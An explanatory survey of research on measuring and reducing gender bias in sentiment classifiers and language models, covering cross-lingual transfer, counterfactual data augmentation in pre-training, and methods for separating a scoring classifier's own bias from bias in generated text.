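Most languages have far fewer labelled reviews than English. A developer who needs a Japanese classifier can take a multilingual base model, fine-tune it on English reviews and apply it directly to Japanese text. This method, called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, works because the base model learned both languages in pre-training. To find out whether it also imports bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier:

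| Classifier | Pre-training text | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | target language | 200,000 in the target language |
| Intermediate | many languages | 200,000 in the target language |
| Cross-lingual | many languages | about 2.2 million in English |

The monolingual and cross-lingual classifiers differ in both their pre-training and their labels, so comparing only those two wouldn't reveal the source of a bias. The intermediate classifier, which few developers would choose in practice, splits the change into two parts:

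effect of pre-training = intermediate − monolingual

effect of labels = cross-lingual − intermediate

Suppose the mean polarity difference is −0.01 for the monolingual classifier, −0.11 for the intermediate one and −0.08 for the cross-lingual one. In that case, multilingual pre-training shifted the difference by −0.10, towards women, and the English labels shifted it back by +0.03.

No classifier in the study combines monolingual pre-training with English labels, because a base model pre-trained only on Japanese can learn little from English reviews. The effect of the labels is therefore known only for the multilingual base model.

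### Gender bias in five languages

The tests used the English template sentences of Kiritchenko and Mohammad and the versions in four other languages from *Bias Beyond English*. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues plot the mean polarity differences without listing their values, but they describe how each language changed:

| Language | Gender agreement | Gender bias after switching to multilingual | Main source of the change |
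|---|---|---|---|
| English | weak or none | larger | pre-training |
| Japanese | weak or none | larger | pre-training |
| Chinese | weak or none | larger | English labels |
| German | strong | smaller | pre-training |
| Spanish | strong | smaller | pre-training |

The researchers had predicted this pattern from grammar. In languages with gender agreement, such as Spanish, adjectives and articles change with the gender of a noun. Earlier studies had found that agreement adds gender information to a model's representations of words, and that models with more of this information tend to show more gender bias. The researchers therefore expected that mixing in languages with agreement would increase the bias in English, Japanese and Chinese. They expected that mixing in languages without agreement would reduce it in German and Spanish, where a monolingual model already has a lot of gender information.

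All five languages changed as predicted, which would happen once in 32 times if each were independently as likely to change one way as the other. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because all five comparisons involve the same multilingual base model, and a peculiarity of that model could affect several languages at once. Chinese also fits the explanation badly. The prediction was about pre-training, but the bias in Chinese changed mainly because of the English labels, and its average reversed sign while staying about the same size.

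The Japanese classifiers show that an average can hide different kinds of error. The monolingual classifier had almost no bias, while both multilingual ones clearly favoured women. In the intermediate classifier, most of the change came from pairs in which one version was neutral and the other positive or negative. The cross-lingual classifier made fewer such changes but gave the highest label too often to sentences about women.

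Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that cross-lingual transfer usually makes bias worse. For gender, this holds in English, Japanese and Chinese, but not in German or Spanish. Their conclusion rests partly on the results for race and immigration, such as a very large increase in bias in German after multilingual pre-training. In *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024) similarly concludes that multilingual transfer often worsens fairness in general, while transfer within one language generally improves it.

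*Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (2023) adapted English sentiment templates to Italian, Chinese, Hebrew and Spanish. Predictions varied more between groups after multilingual fine-tuning than after multilingual pre-training. This result covers race, religion and nationality as well as gender, so it may not hold for gender alone.

### What else changed with the base model

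The monolingual and multilingual base models differ in size as well as in pre-training text. The monolingual models have about 110 million parameters and vocabularies of 30,000 to 32,000 items, while the multilingual model has 179 million parameters and a vocabulary of 120,000. Each vocabulary item uses 768 parameters, so the larger vocabulary accounts for nearly all of the additional 69 million. The rest of the network is about the same size but handles many languages instead of one.

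The two vocabularies also split words differently, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect could matter most in languages with many word forms, such as German. They fine-tuned the multilingual model with a learning rate 100 times as high, so each training step could change its parameters much more. Any of these differences might alter the bias. The researchers leave open whether the model carried stereotypes from one language to another or whether the bias is a side effect of multilingual training.

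The comparison of labels is also confounded, because the cross-lingual classifier learned from eleven times as many reviews as the intermediate one, as well as from a different language. English is a useful check because both classifiers learned from English reviews, which differed only in amount and source. Despite those differences, the base model caused most of the change in English.

Accuracy might explain some of the results. The monolingual classifiers had F1 scores between 0.56 for Chinese and 0.65 for English on reviews in their own language. The cross-lingual classifier's score of 0.69 was measured on American reviews. If it was much less accurate in Japanese or Chinese, erratic scoring could partly explain its larger changes in those languages.

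Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also tested smaller, distilled versions of the base models. Distillation tended to reduce gender bias in monolingual classifiers, but it increased the bias of the cross-lingual classifier in German, Spanish and Chinese. For gender bias, their advice to consider compressed models is therefore better supported for monolingual classifiers than for cross-lingual ones.

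### Three properties of the text

To learn which feature of a text causes bias, researchers have to change that feature and leave the rest alone. One candidate is how often each gender appears. According to figures cited in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022), about 70% of the gendered sentences in Wikipedia refer to men, and the training data of Google's language model PaLM contained five and a half times as many male pronouns as female ones. The contexts in which "he" and "she" appear could also matter, including the professions and activities mentioned nearby and the sentiment of the text.

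An invented example shows why these properties need separate tests. Suppose a text has 10,000 sentences with "he", of which 60% are positive, and 2,000 sentences with "she", of which 50% are positive. Different ways of altering the text have different effects:

| Change to the text | Sentences with "he" | Positive | Sentences with "she" | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 60% | 2,000 | 50% |
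| Add similar sentences about women | 10,000 | 60% | 10,000 | 50% |
| Include both versions of every sentence | 12,000 | 58% | 12,000 | 58% |
| Keep only the swapped versions | 2,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 60% |
| Replace every "he" with "she" | 0 | – | 12,000 | 58% |

Adding sentences about women equalises the number of sentences about women and men but leaves the gap in sentiment. Including both the original and gender-swapped versions of every sentence equalises the numbers and the sentiment, while keeping only the swapped versions reverses the gap. The number of sentences could also affect a score because a model learns less reliable representations of rare words, but this effect could go in either direction.

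A researcher could remove the gap in sentiment without changing how often each pronoun appears by swapping the pronoun in 167 positive sentences about men and 167 negative sentences about women. Both groups would then be about 58% positive. The experiments described below instead changed how often each gender appeared, the contexts it appeared in, or both, and any change in sentiment was a by-product.

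### Both versions of Wikipedia sentences

Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, applied counterfactual data augmentation to pre-training. They made a gender-swapped copy of each English Wikipedia sentence that contained a word from a list of gendered pairs, so that "the man who pioneered the church" also appeared as "the woman who pioneered the church". They left other sentences unchanged, then pre-trained BERT large and ALBERT large from scratch on both the original and swapped text.

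They didn't test sentiment classification. One of their three tests was coreference resolution, with the same bias correlation that Sellam and colleagues later used. In another, a model rated how similar "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking" were to "A nurse is walking". Here too, the measure was a correlation with the share of women in each profession. The last test was to predict professions from biographies. Its measure was how steeply the gap in recognition between men and women changed with the share of women in a profession. Zero means no bias on all three:

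| Test | BERT large: bias | BERT large: accuracy | ALBERT large: bias | ALBERT large: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.37 → 0.25 | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.50 → 0.12 | 0.92 → 0.91 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 → 0.06 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.20 | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.36 → 0.38 | 0.86 → 0.85 |

The bias fell considerably in two of the tests, while accuracy fell by at most 0.01. Some of the bias returned during fine-tuning on sentence similarity, but it stayed below the level of the original BERT. It didn't fall at all in the biographies, and Steed and colleagues later had the same difficulty with biographies. Gender has less to do with the label in film reviews, so balanced pre-training might have a more lasting effect on bias in sentiment classifiers, but Webster and colleagues' results can't confirm this.

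The swap's effect was limited because its list of word pairs did not include first names. Webster and colleagues also had the models complete sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college" and counted the completions that depended significantly on gender. For BERT, the average per template fell from 1.0 to 0.1 with nouns such as "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 with first names. A test of sentiment bias that used first names might therefore show little improvement even if one that used pronouns did.

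They also tried a method that needs less computation, which was to continue training the public models on the swapped sentences alone. This had a stronger effect but sometimes reversed the original associations. The invented example shows how that can happen, since keeping only the swapped versions reverses the gap.

Webster and colleagues averaged each result over five fine-tuning runs, all starting from the same pre-trained model. To avoid relying on one model, Sellam and colleagues continued pre-training each of their 25 BERT models on this kind of text for 50,000 steps, and also trained new models on it from scratch. Both studies measured bias in coreference rather than sentiment.

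### Changing pronouns partway through pre-training

Repeating only part of the pre-training takes less compute and allows a more controlled comparison. *Pythia* (2023) presents a family of language models with public training data in a known order. The researchers started from earlier saved copies of four models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 7% of their training (21 billion tokens). They kept the text and its order the same but changed every masculine pronoun to a feminine one. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21%.

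This experiment didn't test sentiment either. In one test, the models read sentences about two occupations and judged whether "him" or "her" could replace one of them, such as "the librarian". The share of stereotypical answers fell at every model size, and the largest model now went against the stereotypes more often than it followed them. The models also chose fewer of the stereotypical sentences in a revised version of CrowS-Pairs. Performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell only slightly. All of these results appear as graphs.

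Replacing every "he" with "she" puts "she" into contexts where it was rare, such as sentences about mechanics, so the experiment may not isolate the effect of pronoun frequency, as the researchers say it does. The fall in stereotypical answers is also hard to interpret. If "him" and "her" are the stereotypical answer equally often, a model that always answers "her" scores exactly one half, which looks like no bias. This can't fully explain the largest model's score, which was below one half.

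In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change, using the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, another open family of language models. They identified the professions for which a model resolved pronouns correctly only when the pronouns fit the stereotype. Then they searched a stretch of the training data for documents that mentioned those professions and changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. A grammar program decided whether "his" should become "her" or "hers". Finally, they repeated that stretch of training, which was 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one.

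The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and other sentences shrank in both models, for professions dominated by men and for those dominated by women. The effect was larger in the smaller model, which had also been more biased. This is good evidence that it matters which documents a pronoun appears in, although the change also made the less stereotypical pronoun somewhat more common overall. The pronouns didn't have to refer to the person with the profession, only to appear in the same document.

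Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each run three times. Even runs with identical data and starting points gave different results, which they attribute to how training is distributed over many processors. They measured bias early in pre-training, so the effect might fade as training continues. Like the other experiments, theirs measured coreference and not sentiment.

### FairBERTa and film reviews

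Qian and colleagues came closest to testing the question for sentiment. They rewrote the text used to pre-train RoBERTa and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the rewritten text. They did the rewriting with a language model they had trained on 98,583 rewrites by paid workers, rather than with a list of word pairs. The model could change a whole chain of references, for example by turning a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor with "his mother". In each stretch of 256 tokens, a program randomly chose one word that indicated a person's gender, race or age, and a new value for that attribute. The new gender could also be non-binary or unspecified. The rewritten text replaced the original, so the amount of text stayed the same.

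Four experts checked 300 of the examples the workers had rewritten and found incomplete or incorrect changes in 25.7% of them, such as "In her second year he neglected his medical studies".

Qian and colleagues made one version of FairBERTa with 160 gigabytes of text and another with 16 gigabytes. To test them on sentiment, they fine-tuned each version on SST-2, the film review phrases that Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi used, and counted label flips after rewriting the test sentences. An expert who checked 25 of the rewritten sentences agreed with the original label every time. The percentages correspond to flips among about 196 sentences, which are the 22.5% of the 872 test sentences that the program could rewrite:

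| Pre-training text | Base model | Accuracy | Label flips | Number of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | RoBERTa | 93.9% | 1.02% | 2 |
| 16 GB | FairBERTa | 92.7% | 2.04% | 4 |
| 160 GB | RoBERTa | 93.5% | 2.55% | 5 |
| 160 GB | FairBERTa | 94.6% | 1.02% | 2 |

FairBERTa had fewer flips than RoBERTa with the larger text and more with the smaller one. It had six flips in total across both sizes, and RoBERTa had seven. Even the difference between five and two is weak evidence, because seven flips would split at least that unevenly about 45% of the time if both models were equally likely to flip. The larger RoBERTa is also the original public model, while Qian and colleagues trained the other three.

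Fewer than half of the rewritten sentences involved gender, and the rest involved race or age. Label flips also have no direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether FairBERTa favours men or women. It therefore provides no clear evidence that balanced pre-training reduces gender bias in sentiment classifiers.

The evidence is somewhat better for other tasks. Averaged over five classification tasks including SST-2, label flips fell from 4.75% to 4.25% with the smaller text and from 4.66% to 3.57% with the larger. Average accuracy over six tasks rose slightly, by 0.06 and 0.36 percentage points respectively.

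For sentiment, rewriting the labelled data as well raised flips from two sentences to six for the smaller RoBERTa, but lowered them to two, two and one for the other three models. Qian and colleagues found the lowest average over all tasks when they rewrote both the pre-training text and the labelled data of the larger model.

### Recent work and influences outside the text

Most later studies have continued training existing models on balanced text. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) did this for BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and measured bias by the probabilities the models gave to hidden words. This measure may be a poor guide to bias in a classifier built on the model, since Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the most widely used bias measure for pre-trained models does not predict how fair they are after fine-tuning.

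Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, warn that simple swaps can make a model worse at normal language because the swapped sentences differ from its training text. They had a larger language model rephrase each swapped sentence with more context, then discarded the rewrites that were hardest for the smaller model to interpret. This reduced bias on two tests of stereotypes while preserving the models' language ability. They used SST-2 only to check accuracy. The method makes it harder to tell what reduced the bias, since the machine-written text differs from the original in more than gender.

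Bias can also change without any change to the content of the text. Webster and colleagues trained BERT large for another 100,000 steps on ordinary Wikipedia text with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The correlation in the coreference test fell from 0.37 to 0.10, a larger drop than with balanced text, but accuracy also fell, from 0.93 to 0.88.

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares encoders with decoders, which predict each word from the ones before it. The researchers pre-trained both on the same open data and had them choose pronouns for sentences about occupations. The encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often, and the decoders had a slightly stronger preference for male pronouns. Some of this gap may come from the test, because the encoders filled in a hidden word while the decoders compared the probabilities of whole sentences.

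## Can the measure be applied to large language models?

Testers can apply the measure to large language models in two ways. They can prompt a model to rate the male and female versions of a text and subtract one rating from the other. They can also have the model write a text based on each version and score the results with a sentiment classifier. Prompted ratings are noisier than a fine-tuned encoder's scores, and they are harder to trace to a cause. Scores of generated text are reliable only if the tester accounts for the classifier's own gender bias.

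### Turning answers into scores

A fine-tuned classifier computes a probability for each class, but a prompted language model writes an answer. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) describes two ways of getting a label from it. One is to search the written answer for a label, recording nothing if there are several labels or none. The other is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "positive" and "negative" as its next word. Those probabilities also give a polarity score:

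polarity score = P("positive") / (P("positive") + P("negative"))

Suppose the probabilities are 0.54 and 0.36 for the male version of a review, and 0.50 and 0.40 for the female version. The scores are 0.60 and 0.56, a difference of +0.04. Both labels are "positive", so a tester who saw only the labels would record a difference of zero.

If the provider doesn't reveal these probabilities, the tester can repeat the question and use the share of "positive" answers as the score, but this is imprecise. With 1,000 pairs, 20 repetitions per version and scores around 0.6, sampling alone gives the mean polarity difference a standard error of about 0.005, so a bias of 0.01 would often go undetected.

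Asking the model for a number takes fewer resources. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), 16 models rated the gender associations of physical descriptions from 1 to 7, and the written ratings were consistent with the token probabilities. The choice of scale may still matter. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) examines this for sentiment and other tasks by changing only the scale.

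Prompt wording affects some models less than others. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, GPT-6 Luna's results had a standard deviation of 0.008 across prompts, about the same as between two runs with one prompt (0.009). A small general-purpose model was more sensitive, giving 178 invalid answers with English instructions but only 6 with Italian ones. English instructions also strengthened its preference for the first option on the list. Such a preference partly cancels out in a counterfactual pair because both versions come with the same prompt. Invalid answers are a bigger problem, since dropping them could distort the average if they are more common for one gender.

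*EQUITRIAGE* submitted 500 patient descriptions to Gemini 3 Flash twice, with identical settings, to measure how often answers change by chance. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was zero, but language models don't always repeat their answers even at zero.

The source of a difference is also harder to identify. After pre-training, developers train a language model to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer, and either stage could add, remove or reverse a gender difference. A researcher can therefore learn little about the pre-training text by comparing two finished models, and would have to test saved copies from each stage, as Vo and colleagues did for other kinds of preference.

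### Emotions in gender-swapped captions

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* tests emotions instead of polarity. The researchers took 1,000 automatically generated captions of photographs and made a male, a female and a gender-neutral version of each. They then asked six models which of 26 emotions the person was probably feeling. For each emotion, they used a chi-square test to check whether a model chose it more often for one gender than for the other:

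| Model | Emotions with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | doubt/confusion |
| Mistral 7B | pleasure |
| Llama 3.3 70B | anticipation, sensitivity |
| GPT-5 mini | none |
| DeepSeek | none |
| TinyLlama | none |

The researchers conclude that the first three models are biased. However, only four of the 155 tests gave significant results, and chance alone could produce about eight at the 5% level.

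The lack of significant results for the other models doesn't show that they are fair, because the test compares total counts and doesn't account for the pairing of captions. Suppose a model chooses "happiness" for both versions of 300 captions, for only the female version of 20 and for only the male version of 5. The totals are 320 and 305 out of 1,000, and a chi-square test finds no significant difference (p = 0.47). McNemar's test, which uses only the 25 pairs with different answers, gives a p-value of 0.003.

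The researchers also tried four remedies on Mistral 7B. Adding "Disregard any gender bias you have" to the prompt left one emotion with a significant difference, as before, and so did asking the model to explain its reasoning first. Adding an example in which a man and a woman had the same emotions raised the number of emotions with one to five. Only fine-tuning removed all significant differences. The researchers fine-tuned the model on male and female versions of 100 other captions, with the same emotion labels for both, which is a form of counterfactual data augmentation.

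The fall from one significant emotion to none is somewhat more convincing than such a small change would normally be, because the fine-tuned model selected about 5,700 emotions for each gender, compared with about 3,000 before, and larger counts make a difference easier to detect. However, the result comes from a single model.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral on 200 captions about women and another on 200 about men, then gave both the same 1,000 gender-neutral captions. The copy trained on captions about women chose "suffering" 79 times, compared with 20 for the other copy, and "disquietment" 76 times, compared with 188. The training captions differed in content as well as gender, so the chance selection of captions may partly explain these results.

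### Words that pull neutral text one way

Many template sentences express no opinion, and prompted models are particularly unreliable on such text. Chen and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 7,323 tweets and 12,748 Reddit comments that people had labelled neutral. The models called between 63% and 90% of the tweets positive or negative, compared with 27% for a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on similar tweets. The language models mislabelled between 72% and 91% of the Reddit comments, and all five tended to label them negative.

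Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to learned associations. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative on the grounds that the writer was not looking forward to the working week. Across different prompts and temperatures, each model's error rate had a standard deviation of only four to six percentage points, so a badly worded prompt is unlikely to be the main cause.

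To find out which words were responsible, they measured the share of each text's words in categories such as work, family, anger, male words and female words. They grouped texts with similar shares and correlated each group's share with its error rate. Every model had moderate to strong correlations for some categories. Averaging within groups removes much of the variation between individual texts, which makes the correlations look stronger.

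These correlations don't show that a gendered word causes an error. Comments that mention a mother may often be about illness or quarrels, and the model may be reacting to those. Swapping the gendered word can separate the two explanations. If a model labels both "My mother called yesterday" and "My father called yesterday" negative, it has misread neutral text but shows no gender difference.

### Related tests on newer models

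The closest recent tests concern judgements other than sentiment. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) asked six models whether statements were true, changing only the gender in the speaker's job title. Between 5.8% and 23.6% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model and the versions compared. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest rates of change but no clear direction, so its signed average could be close to zero. Five of the six models had a significant tendency in one direction.

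*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 11,270 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Changing the gender of the people involved altered only a minority of the models' verdicts, but the changes consistently favoured women. The writer's odds of being blamed fell by 9% to 52% when the writer was changed to a woman, and rose by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2 when the other person was.

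This is a problem for tests that swap every gendered word at once. In an all-female version of a conflict, the writer's gender lowers the odds that the models blame her, and the other person's gender raises them. If the two effects multiply, even the largest reduction (0.48) and the smallest increase (2.7) give a factor of about 1.3, so the models would blame the writer more often in the all-female version. A tester could easily mistake this for a bias against women. Swapping one person at a time avoids the problem, and it also makes sense for reviews and complaints that involve several people.

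None of these tests compares error rates between texts written by men and those written by women, as Smirnov and colleagues did when they found more errors on men's posts.

### Scoring what a language model writes

In the second use, a language model writes text and a separate classifier scores it. Huang and colleagues described this method in 2019. They had language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "My best friend, [name], is a". They used ten such beginnings, each with 17 male and 17 female names, and generated 1,000 continuations for every combination of beginning and name. This many are needed because a model may produce a positive continuation one time and a negative one the next, even from the same words.

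Huang and colleagues compared the score distributions using an unsigned distance, and they present the results for names only in graphs, so their experiment doesn't give a mean polarity difference. A tester could calculate one from the same kind of data by subtracting the average score for female names from the average for male names. In most of the study's comparisons, GPT-2 had larger distances than two models the researchers had trained on news articles and Wikipedia.

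Because a sentiment classifier could itself be biased, they used three. One was Google's commercial tool and another was a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, the kind of classifier that had favoured men by 0.040 in Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi's test. The third counted the positive words p and negative words n from a fixed list and calculated p / (p + n), or 0.5 if a text contained neither. Since the list had no names or gendered words, changing only those words could not affect the score. However, this classifier was only 69.6% accurate on film reviews, compared with 92.7% for BERT.

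Huang and colleagues also had people rate 100 generated sentences. The correlations between the classifiers' scores and these ratings ranged from 0.67 to 0.79. These correlations show that the classifiers measured sentiment reasonably well, but a constant shift of 0.02 in the scores for one gender would hardly change them.

A language model can also do well on this test by ignoring the person in the prompt. Huang and colleagues found that one of their models, after a very strong correction for bias, wrote almost the same text about a new job as a sheriff and as a designer, and the text had little to do with either job. They therefore also measured whether the continuations were relevant to the prompt.

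### Summaries of care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) applied the method to a practical task. Social workers in a London borough had written descriptions of older people's care needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman selected descriptions of 200 to 500 words and left out those that a gender swap would make implausible, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. He used Llama 3 to correct the spelling and write a version of each text for the other gender. He kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and, apart from gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

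Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, BART and T5, dated from 2019, and the other two, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, from 2024. Rickman scored the summaries with two classifiers. SiEBERT labels each sentence positive or negative, while Regard, which its developers designed to detect bias towards social groups, gives a score from 0 to 1. These are the estimated differences as male minus female, with the published signs reversed:

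| Summariser | Regard | SiEBERT |
|---|---|---|
| BART | +0.0036 | −0.0094* |
| T5 | +0.0049* | +0.0100* |
| Gemma | −0.0069* | −0.0420* |
| Llama 3 | +0.0021 | +0.0055 |

An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level. Both classifiers rated Gemma's summaries as more negative about men, and this result held in every alternative analysis. The differences for BART and T5 were no longer significant in some of those analyses, and the two classifiers gave opposite directions for BART. The classifiers' scores correlated at only 0.09, so they were measuring quite different things. Neither classifier was trained on care records, in which a plain statement of someone's needs may sound negative.

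Gemma's difference reflects how its summaries described men's and women's health. They used 4.7% more physical health terms and 8.1% more mental health terms for men. "Complex" appeared 167 times in the men's summaries and 105 times in the women's, and 18 of the 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched for invented diagnoses and found only 18 in all the summaries, so Gemma was mainly leaving out women's problems rather than inventing men's.

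A more positive score therefore did not benefit women. Councils allocate care according to need, and a manager who reads a milder summary might give the case a lower priority, though Rickman did not observe any such decisions. Some of the difference in sentiment may also come from style, because Gemma often began women's summaries with phrases like "The text describes" and men's summaries with the man himself.

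Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, themes or individual words. These results apply to one version of each model and to fairly short records. Rickman notes that another study found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

### Separating the text from the classifier

If a classifier gives a lower score to the summary about a man, the summary may really be more negative, or the classifier may score male words lower. The observed difference combines the two:

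observed difference = difference in the text + classifier's own bias

*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) names this dependence on possibly biased classifiers as a weakness of sentiment-based tests. More summaries won't help, because the classifier makes the same error each time. To separate the two parts, a tester can swap the gendered words in each finished summary and score it again. With invented numbers:

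| Summary | With male words | With female words |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the male record | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Written from the female record | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The observed difference between the two summaries as the model wrote them is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. Each row contains one summary in two versions, so a difference within a row comes from the classifier. These differences are −0.03 and −0.04, which average −0.035. Each column contains both summaries with words of the same gender. The differences within columns are −0.01 and −0.02, and their average, −0.015, estimates the real difference in the text. The two averages add up to the observed −0.05, and most of the apparent bias comes from the classifier.

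The two parts can also cancel. If the classifier favoured male words by 0.015, the observed difference would be zero and the tester would miss the real difference. The method relies on accurate swaps, which are difficult for words that have no good counterpart.

Rickman did a similar check before the summaries existed, by scoring both versions of the original records, and reported the results in an earlier working paper with the same title (Rickman, 2025). A third classifier, based on DistilBERT, scored the male versions 0.0071 lower, and Rickman excluded it. That classifier could have made summaries with no real difference appear more negative about men, by about as much as Gemma's did on Regard.

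For the two classifiers Rickman kept, the differences were about +0.0006 and not significant. Their standard errors give 95% confidence intervals from about −0.0003 to +0.0014 for Regard and from −0.002 to +0.003 for SiEBERT. Gemma's differences of −0.0069 and −0.0420 lie far outside these ranges, so the classifiers' bias on the original records cannot explain them. The classifiers might score gendered words differently in summaries, which are shorter and differ in style. Rescoring gender-swapped copies of the summaries would test this.

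Another solution is to hide gender from the scorer. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) replaced gendered terms with neutral ones through manual review and compared a language model's judgements with those of human readers.

Using a language model to do the scoring does not remove the problem. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, responded to 1,298 descriptions of bad behaviour, each written in one version by a man and in another by a woman. Gemini 3 Pro then rated the responses. In conflicts between partners, responses put the full blame on male writers more often than on female writers, by an average of 23 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 90.2% for men and 67.9% for women. In public conflicts, where only the writer's gender changed, the average gap was 6 points.

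Si and colleagues told the evaluator to rate the wording of the response, not the behaviour. But a response that mentions "your girlfriend" can still suggest the writer's gender, and Sharma and colleagues showed that language models can judge identical conduct differently depending on who is involved. The 23-point gap is probably too large to come from the evaluator alone, but part of it could. Swapping the gendered words in the responses and having Gemini rate them again would show how much of the gap comes from the evaluator.
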